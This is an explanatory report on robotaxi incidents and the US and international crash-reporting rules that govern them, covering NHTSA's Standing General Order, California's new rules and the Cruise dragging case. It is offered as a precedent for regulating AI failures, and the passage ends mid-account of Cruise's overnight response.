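# Robotaxi crashes as precedents for reporting and regulating AI failures

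## Robotaxis, their regulators and the main incidents

A robotaxi is a car for hire that drives itself within set limits, usually with no human driver on board. Passengers order one through a phone app. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest service in the United States. Tesla and Zoox, which belongs to Amazon, compete with it there, and Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run services in China. Two other companies, the ride-hailing company Uber and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, stopped developing robotaxis some time after crashes that made national news.

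Few other AI systems face as much official scrutiny as robotaxis. In the United States, companies must report certain robotaxi crashes to the federal government, independent experts investigate some of them, and regulators can compel a recall or withdraw a permit. Anyone drafting rules for the failures of other AI systems can therefore use robotaxi regulation as a precedent, in the sense of an example to copy or avoid rather than a binding court ruling.

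### Levels, limits and remote help

SAE International, an engineers' standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Millions of vehicles already have this kind of driver assistance, according to *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a guide from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). From Level 3 up, the hardware and software perform the whole driving task and are together called an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 system may still require a human to take the wheel. A Level 4 system, the kind used in robotaxis, must manage without one, which includes bringing the car to a safe stop when something goes wrong, but it only has to work under the conditions it was built for. A Level 5 system would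 work under all conditions.

The person in the driver's seat of a Level 2 car is supposed to catch the system's mistakes, even if they aren't paying attention, whereas nobody on board a Level 4 car has that job. The distinction can blur in practice, since Tesla sells a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and also runs a robotaxi service. NHTSA found that companies had filed some crash reports for Level 2 systems as ADS and the reverse, and has been working with them to correct the data.

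An ADS's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive, such as roads, speeds and weather. In California, the description of this domain is also a legal document, because the state must approve it. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) gives the version that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles last approved in November 2025. It maps the service areas, describes the types of road and covers both of the company's vehicle models, the Jaguar I-Pace and the Ojai.

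A company can also shrink the domain quickly. In April 2026 an empty Waymo drove into flood water in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company began that same day to exclude conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps. These measures were meant to keep the cars away from deep water, which the software could not yet handle any better.

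Remote assistance helps with some scenes the software cannot handle alone, such as a lane blocked by a delivery truck. The system can send images and a question to human staff elsewhere, who answer or suggest a path while the ADS continues to steer and brake. In remote driving, by contrast, a distant person works the controls. Remote assistance staff are still part of the safety arrangements. When Waymo's cars kept entering freeway construction zones in the spring of 2026, the remedy in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) included expanded remote assistance for cars already inside such a zone.

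### The size of the fleets

NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive, but Waymo's recalls give a decent estimate of its fleet size. A recall report must state the number of vehicles affected, Waymo owns all of its cars, and a fault in shared software tends to affect nearly all of them. The company listed 3,067 vehicles in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed that December, and 3,791 in the flood recall of May 2026. Two recalls in November 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles each, about 46% more than in December 2025. This appears to be the whole fleet, as Rivers (2026) noted in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported a target of 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, which the company will fund partly from $5 billion in new debt.

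Counts of the cities Waymo serves vary slightly. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) gave 13 metropolitan areas after Waymo opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September 2026. It also cited Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, which together made up well over half the fleet. In mid-November, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) gave 15 cities, while *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gave 13 operating areas on the same day. The sources may have drawn the boundaries differently.

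Waymo adds about 50 million autonomous miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). With some 4,000 cars, that comes to roughly 135 miles per car per day. The California DMV (2026) counted just over 9 million miles for all the companies testing autonomous vehicles in the state in the year to November 2025, a distance that Waymo's fleet now covers in about 17 days. Passenger numbers are easier to establish in California, where companies must file them with the state. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, about 51,000 a day. The cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger.

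Figures for the other operators are older and less complete. Tesla opened its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and began giving some rides without one in January 2026. Zoox, whose car has no steering wheel or pedals, began public rides in Las Vegas in September 2025 and recalled 332 vehicles that December. In China, Baidu reported that its Apollo Go service had passed 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Pony.ai reported 961 robotaxis the following month and WeRide about 750. All three Chinese companies were expanding, so these figures indicate their scale in late 2025, not their current ranking.

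### Who holds which power

In the United States, several agencies split the work of licensing robotaxis, monitoring how they drive and punishing their owners. Which of them acts depends a good deal on what went wrong and where.

NHTSA regulates the vehicle but does not approve it before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which deal with equipment and crash protection more than with driving skill. A car that does not meet the standards needs an exemption. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), by the law firm Sidley, describes separate exemption routes for research and commercial vehicles, and notes that the commercial route, which a robotaxi business would need, requires a more extensive application.

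NHTSA's powers are strongest once cars are on the road. Its Standing General Order 2021-01 requires named companies to report certain crashes. Its Office of Defects Investigation can then open a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of a defect inquiry, and the agency can eventually compel a recall. In a recall, the manufacturer is legally required to give notice of a safety defect and remedy it. For a robotaxi, the remedy is often a software update that doesn't require a garage visit. If NHTSA doubts that a remedy worked, it can open a recall query. It opened one in November 2026 for 2,895 Waymo vehicles that had already received a software update to prevent them from passing stopped school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

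The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates why a crash happened and recommends changes, but it cannot punish anyone or order a recall. The NTSB and NHTSA sometimes examine the same event. After a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened a preliminary evaluation to look for a defect in the vehicle, and the NTSB began its own inquiry into the collision.

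States decide who may drive on their roads, and California has the most elaborate system for robotaxis. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (the California DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a human driver, testing without one, and deployment, meaning service to the public. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies had permission to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and six had received a permit to test without one. Cruise had lost both its driverless testing permit and its deployment permit.

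To sell rides, a company needs both a DMV permit and one from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger carriers. When CPUC (2026) staff approved a Waymo filing in August, they traced this arrangement to a 2018 decision that allowed pilot services without fares and a 2020 decision that set the terms for charging. New DMV regulations also set standards for remote staff and let local emergency officials declare temporary zones that robotaxis must leave and may not enter, according to Sierra Daily News. A company whose cars ignore an order to leave or stay out risks having its permit restricted or suspended.

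Other states have required less. Arizona let companies start driverless service once they had certified in writing that their cars could obey traffic law and stop safely after a failure. Texas required little beyond registration, insurance and a data recorder until a 2025 law also required state authorisation. Police handle individual incidents by directing traffic, closing lanes, investigating crashes and writing citations, though it is less obvious whom to cite when a car has no human driver.

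Waymo's freeway problems in November 2026 led to the use of several of these powers within days. On 11 November the California DMV restricted the company's deployment permit and barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 19 November the company filed two recalls with NHTSA. One concerned closed freeway lanes and did not yet have a final remedy. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished updating its cars to fix that fault on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

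### Ten incidents, 2018 to 2026

The table lists a selection of incidents that drew an official response or exposed a gap in the rules, so it can't be used to estimate how often robotaxis crash. Nobody was hurt in five of the ten incidents. Two did not involve a robotaxi in service. Uber's car in Tempe was a test vehicle with a paid safety driver, and the Tesla in Key Largo was a private car with Level 2 driver assistance. Both cases still influence arguments about cause and responsibility.

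| Date | Place | Company | What happened | Harm | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March 2018 | Tempe, Arizona | Uber | Test car hit a woman walking a bicycle across the road at night | One death | Arizona halted Uber's tests; NTSB investigation; safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| 25 April 2019 | Key Largo, Florida | Tesla | Car on driver assistance ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle and two people beside it | One death, one severe injury | Federal jury in 2025 put a third of the fault on Tesla |
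| 2 October 2023 | San Francisco | Cruise | Robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her | Severe injuries | DMV suspended driverless permits; recall and fines followed |
| From September 2025 | Atlanta and Austin | Waymo | Robotaxis passed stopped school buses | No collisions, by Waymo's account | 12 citations; recall; NHTSA recall query |
| 23 January 2026 | Santa Monica, California | Waymo | Empty robotaxi struck a 9-year-old crossing near a school | Minor injuries | NHTSA and NTSB investigations |
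| April and May 2026 | Phoenix and San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo | 13 entries into freeway construction zones | None listed by Waymo | Recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| 20 April 2026 | San Antonio, Texas | Waymo | Flood swept an empty robotaxi into a creek | No injuries | Recall of 3,791 vehicles |
| 1 October to 9 November 2026 | US freeways | Waymo | 11 incidents in closed lanes | No collisions or injuries, by Waymo's account | California freeway ban; recall of 4,488 vehicles |
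| 6 November 2026 | San Francisco | Waymo | Robotaxi tried to pass police who were slowing freeway traffic | None reported | DMV cited it in the freeway ban |
| 16 November 2026 | Phoenix | Waymo | Oncoming car hit a stopped robotaxi and pushed it into another | Three people in hospital, one with life-threatening injuries | Police investigation |

Much of what the public knows about the Waymo recalls comes from Waymo. The law requires manufacturers to report defects, so the company described each fault, counted the events and assessed the danger. NHTSA can check such an account, and it had reason to do so in the school bus case. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the incidents reported to the agency took place after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said the fix had reached every car.

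Other rows have evidence from outside the company. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the Santa Monica collision, and Good Morning America's *Federal officials investigate after Waymo self-driving vehicle strikes child near elementary school* (2026) reports the minor injuries. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the car in the San Antonio flood ended up in Salado Creek. Another motorist filmed the Waymo that tried to pass the police in San Francisco, and the clip had spread widely before the DMV's order became public.

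The Phoenix crash shows that a headline may reveal little about what happened. Wong (2026), in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, reported the injuries and the involvement of two Waymos that day. According to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*, surveillance video shows that both robotaxis were stationary when an oncoming car struck one of them. Police said speed may have contributed, and the person with life-threatening injuries was reportedly the driver of the oncoming car.

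## What counts as a reportable crash

NHTSA's current rules are in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. The order bases reporting on whether there was an impact, whether the automated driving system (ADS) was engaged and how bad the outcome was. Fault is considered later, so a crash like the one in Phoenix is reportable even though both robotaxis were standing still.

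NHTSA requires crash reports through an order served on named companies, not through a regulation. It could do this because the federal vehicle safety law lets it demand reports from any person "by general or special order" and treats an automated driving system as motor vehicle equipment. The companies include Honda, Ferrari and the chipmaker NVIDIA. The list had 106 names in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Private car owners and companies that have not received the order have no duty to report under it. NHTSA wants the reports as early evidence of safety defects, to help it decide which crashes to investigate.

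### The conditions

The order defines a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The definition also covers a vehicle that contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle's impact without touching anything itself. If a robotaxi brakes hard in traffic and two cars behind it collide, its operator may have to report the crash.

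The crash must happen on a publicly accessible road in the United States, and the ADS or Level 2 system must have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. A failed attempt to switch the system on within that time also counts. Without this window, a crash would not be reportable if the system shut down just before impact. In October 2021, for example, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California within 2.5 seconds of its ADS shutting down, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Small rounding errors in the software had caused the shutdown.

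The company must also have notice of the crash, which means it has received facts or allegations that would meet the definition, from any source and in any form, "regardless of whether the manufacturer has verified those facts". A news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit is enough. NHTSA defined notice this broadly so that it would hear of crashes while the evidence was fresh.

The reporting deadline depends on what happened in the crash. A company has five calendar days after receiving notice of a crash to report it if someone died, someone went to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployed or a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user. A vulnerable road user is anyone who is not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, such as a pedestrian, a cyclist, a motorcyclist or a person in a wheelchair. For an ADS, but not a Level 2 system, the company must also report a crash within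 five days if any vehicle needed towing. These triggers apply to every person and vehicle in the crash, not only the robotaxi and its occupants.

Less serious ADS crashes go into a monthly report, due on the 15th of the following month. The company must include a crash if it expects the property damage to exceed $1,000. It must also include less costly crashes in which its car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. For example, the company must report a robotaxi that scrapes a post and does $200 of damage, but it can leave out a $600 dent caused by another car bumping into the robotaxi at a red light.

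After a five-day report, the company must file an update by the middle of the next month if it learns something materially new about certain items, including the severity of injuries, whether the system was engaged and the narrative of the crash. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. At that daily rate, 100 missing reports could reach the maximum in 50 days, while a single one would take almost 14 years.

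### A serious injury on Venice Boulevard

Early on Sunday 26 July 2026, a car hit a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles, crossed the double yellow lines and ran into the front left of a Waymo robotaxi. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* summarises the report Waymo filed with NHTSA. According to Waymo, the robotaxi's automated driving system was engaged, and the pedestrian went to hospital with a serious injury. One of the robotaxi's riders also went to hospital, alleging a moderate injury, and a second rider alleged a minor one.

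The collision between the two cars made this a crash involving the Waymo, and it happened on a public road with the ADS engaged. The rider's trip to hospital would have been enough to require a report within five days. The pedestrian's injury met a second criterion, which applies when any vehicle in the crash strikes a vulnerable road user. If Waymo learned of the crash that same Sunday, its report was due by Friday 31 July. The form records the highest severity alleged, so a serious injury entered the federal data under Waymo's name, although the pedestrian was injured before the other car hit the robotaxi.

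Other accounts of the crash differed in their details. Police told the television station ABC7 that one woman had critical injuries and that medics had treated four more people for pain without taking them to hospital. The fire department told the newspaper La Opinión that two people had gone to hospital. Because the order covers alleged injuries, Waymo did not have to resolve these differences before it filed.

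Some in the industry think the definition is too wide. Marsh (2026), in *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01*, objected on behalf of the company Robo Shepherd that it includes many events that manufacturers cannot influence. NHTSA replied that it had deliberately made the definition broad and objective so that companies would make fewer judgement calls about their own crashes. The Cruise collision of October 2023 supports NHTSA's position. There, too, a human driver hit the pedestrian first, and the robotaxi's most serious failure was dragging her afterwards. If companies had to report only the crashes their cars caused, Cruise could have decided for itself whether its car had caused this one.

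The drawback of this approach is that the number of serious injuries in crashes involving Waymo is a poor measure of how many Waymo caused, which someone has to determine by reading the reports.

### From one day to five

Before 2021, NHTSA had to rely mostly on its general early-warning rules for carmakers. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain why these were a poor fit for automated driving. Manufacturers filed quarterly, they reported a death only if a third party was already alleging a defect, and their reports did not identify which vehicles had an ADS or Level 2 system. Companies that operated such vehicles but did not make them did not have to file.

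NHTSA served the first version of the order on 108 companies on 29 June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Companies had to report serious crashes within one day, and at first these included crashes that qualified only because an air bag deployed or a vehicle was towed away. NHTSA (2021) soon decided to give companies five days to report those two kinds. The second amendment, which took effect in May 2023, added the five-day deadline to the order and revised the definition of "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023).

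In late 2024, Reuters reported that one of the incoming president's transition teams had recommended ending the crash-reporting programme, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025). NHTSA kept the order but reduced what companies had to report and gave them more time to report it. The table compares the second and third amendments.

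| Most serious outcome | ADS, 2023 amendment | ADS, 2025 amendment | Level 2, 2023 amendment | Level 2, 2025 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or struck vulnerable road user | One day | Five days | One day | Five days |
| Air bag deployment | Five days | Five days | Five days | Five days |
| Tow-away | Five days | Five days | Five days | No report |
| Damage over $1,000 | Monthly | Monthly | No report | No report |
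| Damage up to $1,000, car hit something or was the only vehicle | Monthly | Monthly | No report | No report |
| Other damage up to $1,000 | Monthly | No report | No report | No report |

Companies had complained that the one-day reporting rule forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays. Extending the deadline to five days matters less in practice because, as NHTSA acknowledged, its own follow-up often did not begin for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash, without waiting for the form. But the agency's argument depends partly on this contact, which is voluntary.

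NHTSA also no longer requires companies to send a monthly report when they have nothing to report, or an automatic update after ten days. If a carmaker and a software developer both know about a crash, only one has to report it, unless they have different information.

### The 2026 renewal

A US agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office, before it can collect this sort of information from companies. NHTSA's March 2023 approval was for three years. In March 2026 the agency invited comments on extending it for another three years and received 14, four of them from the same person. Most supported an extension but asked for changes. In its May notice, NHTSA decided to keep the order as it was.

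NHTSA expects companies to report about 5,425 ADS crashes a year, 2,810 within five days and 2,615 monthly, along with 3,704 Level 2 crashes. Assuming roughly two hours per report and including updates, it estimates the total work at 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous approval. It estimates the labour cost at about $2.4 million for the whole industry.

NHTSA's ADS estimate seems high for now. The California Assembly Transportation Committee counted 927 crashes reported by autonomous vehicle companies in the 12 months before its June 2026 hearing, about a sixth of what NHTSA expects. The gap could narrow if Waymo's fleet grows as planned.

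The industry considers the official estimate of the work too low. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most large carmakers as well as autonomous vehicle developers, pointed out that a company must examine every crash it hears about to find out whether it is reportable. Under the early-warning rules, manufacturers submitted an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022, though not all of these involved cars with driver assistance. NHTSA responded that many reports are straightforward and that two hours is an average. Its response doesn't account for the time companies spend on crashes that turn out not to be reportable, so the work probably takes longer than officially estimated.

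The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the reporting order. Comparable driver assistance was available in roughly half of new vehicles by model year 2025, and the group argued that a scheme covering so much of the market should go through formal rulemaking. NHTSA kept the Level 2 requirement and said that the reports had informed numerous investigations. It is planning a rulemaking to turn the order into a regulation, which would answer the complaint about procedure.

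The alliance also asked for five business days to report a crash instead of five calendar days, and for a crash to count only if the system was engaged within the five seconds before it, instead of 30. NHTSA noted that companies can file early to avoid a weekend and correct their reports later. It kept the 30 seconds to allow for the handover between system and driver, and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the system is in control. Pony.ai's crash would have counted under either window. The longer window matters more when a driver takes over from a Level 2 system and crashes ten or twenty seconds later.

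The consumer group Consumer Reports supported the renewal but had the opposite worry, that companies were missing crashes they should have reported. Consumer Reports (2026) argued that the definition of notice lets a manufacturer avoid its duty to report by not looking for crashes. It cited an NTSB investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system but had not designed the data collection to transmit crash information. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators called. Consumer Reports wants any company technically able to monitor its vehicles to have a duty to identify and report their crashes. It also objected to letting companies redact parts of their reports.

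NHTSA replied that notice can come from any source, not only data sent by the car. That is true, but it leaves a loophole, since a company can still make no effort to look for crashes. The agency does check police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies have missed. The loophole matters less for robotaxis because their operators run the cars themselves and, as NHTSA observed, normally monitor all crashes.

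### When nothing collides

In a January 2026 Consumer Reports survey of 2,228 American adults, 89% said self-driving car companies should have to report collisions "or other incidents that jeopardize safety". The federal order covers only collisions, and a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how much that can leave out.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the local utility's customers in the city, and turned off traffic lights across a large area. Waymo says it programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but that a car sometimes requests a confirmation check first (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025). The company said its cars had handled 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, but some cars stopped where they were. Fortune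 (2025) described some in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

The best account of the consequences is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services. It repeats figures that Waymo had disclosed. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos were operating in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. After 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to retrieve it. The city inferred that the remaining 4%, as many as 64 stops, needed someone at the scene.

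Some of the stops delayed emergency crews and public transport. Firefighters on their way to the burning substation had to move a Waymo to make room for other units. Another Waymo blocked a street near an active fire. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo blocked it. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stalled Waymo delayed one public transport vehicle by 41 minutes.

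None of this was a reportable crash. The definition requires an impact between a vehicle and something else, so it doesn't cover a robotaxi blocking an ambulance, however long the delay, or any harm the delay causes the patient. If a driver swerving around a stalled Waymo had hit another car, Waymo might have had to report it because its vehicle had contributed. If a Waymo had scraped a parked car that evening, the company would have had to include it in a federal report due by 15 January 2026.

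Waymo took longer to release the figures on the stalled cars. At a CPUC conference on 9 January, a Waymo representative said stalled vehicles had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). By mid-February Waymo had voluntarily disclosed the three totals, but it claimed confidentiality for the details, so the city still could not see where the cars had stopped or for how long.

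SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but this was the number of stops, which involved 829 cars. An official definition of a stoppage would have made such mistakes less likely.

NHTSA can act on failures that involve no crash. In the order, the agency says it considers non-crash incidents and may investigate them. Waymo recalled its software over problems with passing school buses and with closed freeway lanes, although it said neither had led to a collision. But companies have no routine duty to report such events. In 2026, several commenters asked for broader reporting, and NHTSA declined, partly because near-miss reports would add to companies' work. It also declined to collect mileage, saying the order was an early-warning system and not a way to compare companies.

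### California's additional reports

California's newest rules, which the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026, fill some of these gaps. Previously, the state required crash reports only from companies that were testing. This left out deployed robotaxis, though in practice the DMV received reports of their crashes too. Now every permit holder must send its crash reports to the DMV in the federal format. The California Assembly Transportation Committee says the state's requirement will remain even if the federal government ends its own.

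The state has also created a category for stalled cars, called vehicle immobilization. It applies when a driverless vehicle stops in an active travel lane and cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, either at the scene or remotely. The company must report how many minutes the stop lasted and what it did to get the car moving. It must also disclose whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, stopped on rail tracks or was one of several of the company's cars that stalled at once. Before the category existed, the DMV knew of such events only through social media and news reports.

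These questions fit the power cut well, but the definition would have excluded most of the stops. Only the 64 or so that ended with a manual retrieval would clearly have counted. The other 1,500 or more ended when the cars drove on, though some may have blocked a lane for a long time first. A duration threshold, like the two minutes in Waymo's own figures, would have included them all, but it would also have produced far more reports, many about brief hesitations.

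Companies must now also report their mileage and certain system failures. Those with a testing permit must report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. Braking counts as hard if the car loses at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph) while decelerating at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second. Hard braking can be a warning of later crashes. The California Assembly Transportation Committee cited a study in which 58% of autonomous vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. But deployed vehicles are exempt, so the state will not routinely receive braking reports for Waymo's passenger service.

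In exchange, California dropped its best-known statistic, the disengagement report. Companies used to report each time the autonomous mode failed during testing or a test driver had to take over for safety. The new system-failure reports cover a narrower set of events.

In California, some information now comes from the police as well as the companies. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car apparently breaks a traffic law, whether or not it hits anything. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The state's sanctions also differ from NHTSA's. A company that submits incorrect or misleading data can lose its permit under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. The same rules require companies to answer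 their emergency hotline within 30 seconds, which would have helped the dispatchers left on hold that December evening.

### The UN regulation

Countries that approve vehicles before sale have had to write a different kind of reporting duty. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). As of early December, it was not yet in force. Countries in the 1958 agreement under which it was adopted have six months to object, starting from a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

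The regulation relies less on pass-or-fail tests than traditional vehicle rules do. A manufacturer must have an audited system for managing safety, make a documented case that its ADS poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report on the ADS's performance on the road. UN News (2026) describes this monitoring as continuous. On paper, the requirement is closer to what Consumer Reports wanted from NHTSA, since a company with a duty to monitor its cars cannot excuse a missing report by saying it wasn't monitoring them.

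Under Regulation 171, an older UN rule on driver assistance, for example, a manufacturer must notify the approval authority "as soon as practical" of any safety-critical occurrence it becomes aware of, if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wanted NHTSA to copy this five-second window. The American order sets a firmer deadline and a longer window before the crash.

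The United States is not part of the 1958 agreement and lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the new regulation will not bind it. The UN forum has prepared a parallel text, a Global Technical Regulation, for countries with systems like the American one. In the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA asked for the public's views on the draft to help form the U.S. position.

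## What makes a report truthful: the Cruise case

A company can meet every deadline in NHTSA's order and still leave the agency with the wrong idea of what happened. It can file a false report or an incomplete one, in which every sentence is true but an important fact is missing. It can also disclose the fact without pointing it out, for instance by supplying a video and leaving viewers to notice the crucial part themselves. Cruise's statements after its robotaxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in October 2023 show how hard it can be to tell these cases apart.

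Most of the evidence comes from Cruise's side. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report in January 2024 with an engineering review by the consultancy Exponent attached. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't cover those at General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, used both documents to build a timeline and advised readers to assume that they show Cruise in the best possible light. If so, the parts that embarrass Cruise are probably reliable.

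### The crash

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light to cross Market Street. The light turned green and both cars set off across the junction. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane in 2.6 seconds. During that time the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because its software predicted she would be out of the way before it arrived. She stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her path.

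The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking. It carried her on its bonnet and roof for more than a second before she fell into the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it. The robotaxi struck her 0.78 seconds later at 18.6 mph and ran over her with its left front wheel. Its software had sent the first braking command only in the last quarter of a second before impact, which reduced its speed by half a mile per hour. The Nissan's driver fled.

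The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman. It stayed still for about a twentieth of a second, then moved again to pull over, with her trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and stopped with a rear tyre on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

### Why the robotaxi moved again

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The robotaxi moved again because its software misidentified where the car had hit the woman. The software located impacts using the positions of objects it had tracked just beforehand. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar, which maps the surroundings with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

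Cruise had programmed its cars to respond to a side impact by trying to reach the outermost lane and stopping there, out of the way of traffic, rather than making an emergency stop. Engineers call such a stable stop a "minimal risk condition". The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not recognize this and kept the car moving. The car could have continued for up to 100 feet. It stopped after 20 because the woman's body was making a wheel slip, and the software treated the mismatch in wheel speeds as a malfunction.

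A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but never identified or tracked them. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and not have driven on without checking. Koopman argued that the car should have waited for remote assistance before moving, and suspected that complaints about stalled robotaxis blocking traffic had encouraged Cruise to have its cars pull over quickly.

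Exponent was more lenient about the first impact, judging that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided the woman and that the robotaxi might not have been able to either. But Exponent also calculated that the robotaxi would have stopped in time if it had begun to brake the instant she landed in its lane. Koopman added that the car had accelerated towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk, where California law requires drivers to slow down. It had also been tracking both the woman and the Nissan without accounting for a possible collision between them. When Cruise released the Quinn Emanuel report, it still wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her", a stronger claim than Exponent had made.

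### What Cruise knew overnight

Cruise's contractors were the first to know about the dragging. Remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, while it was still pulling over. A Cruise employee interviewed them later that month. According to the notes, one had seen the woman land on the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another had seen the car pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them, and Fortune (2024) noted that it remained unclear exactly what the remote team saw. A contractor at the scene found blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the robotaxi had stopped, and photographed the trail. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any of this reached Cruise employees that night.

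The managers had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan throwing the woman into the robotaxi's path and ended before the robotaxi pulled over. Early news stories blamed Cruise alone, and the fire department's statement did not mention the Nissan, so executives spent the night trying to correct the story. At 12:16 a.m. the communications team wrote in a draft for reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

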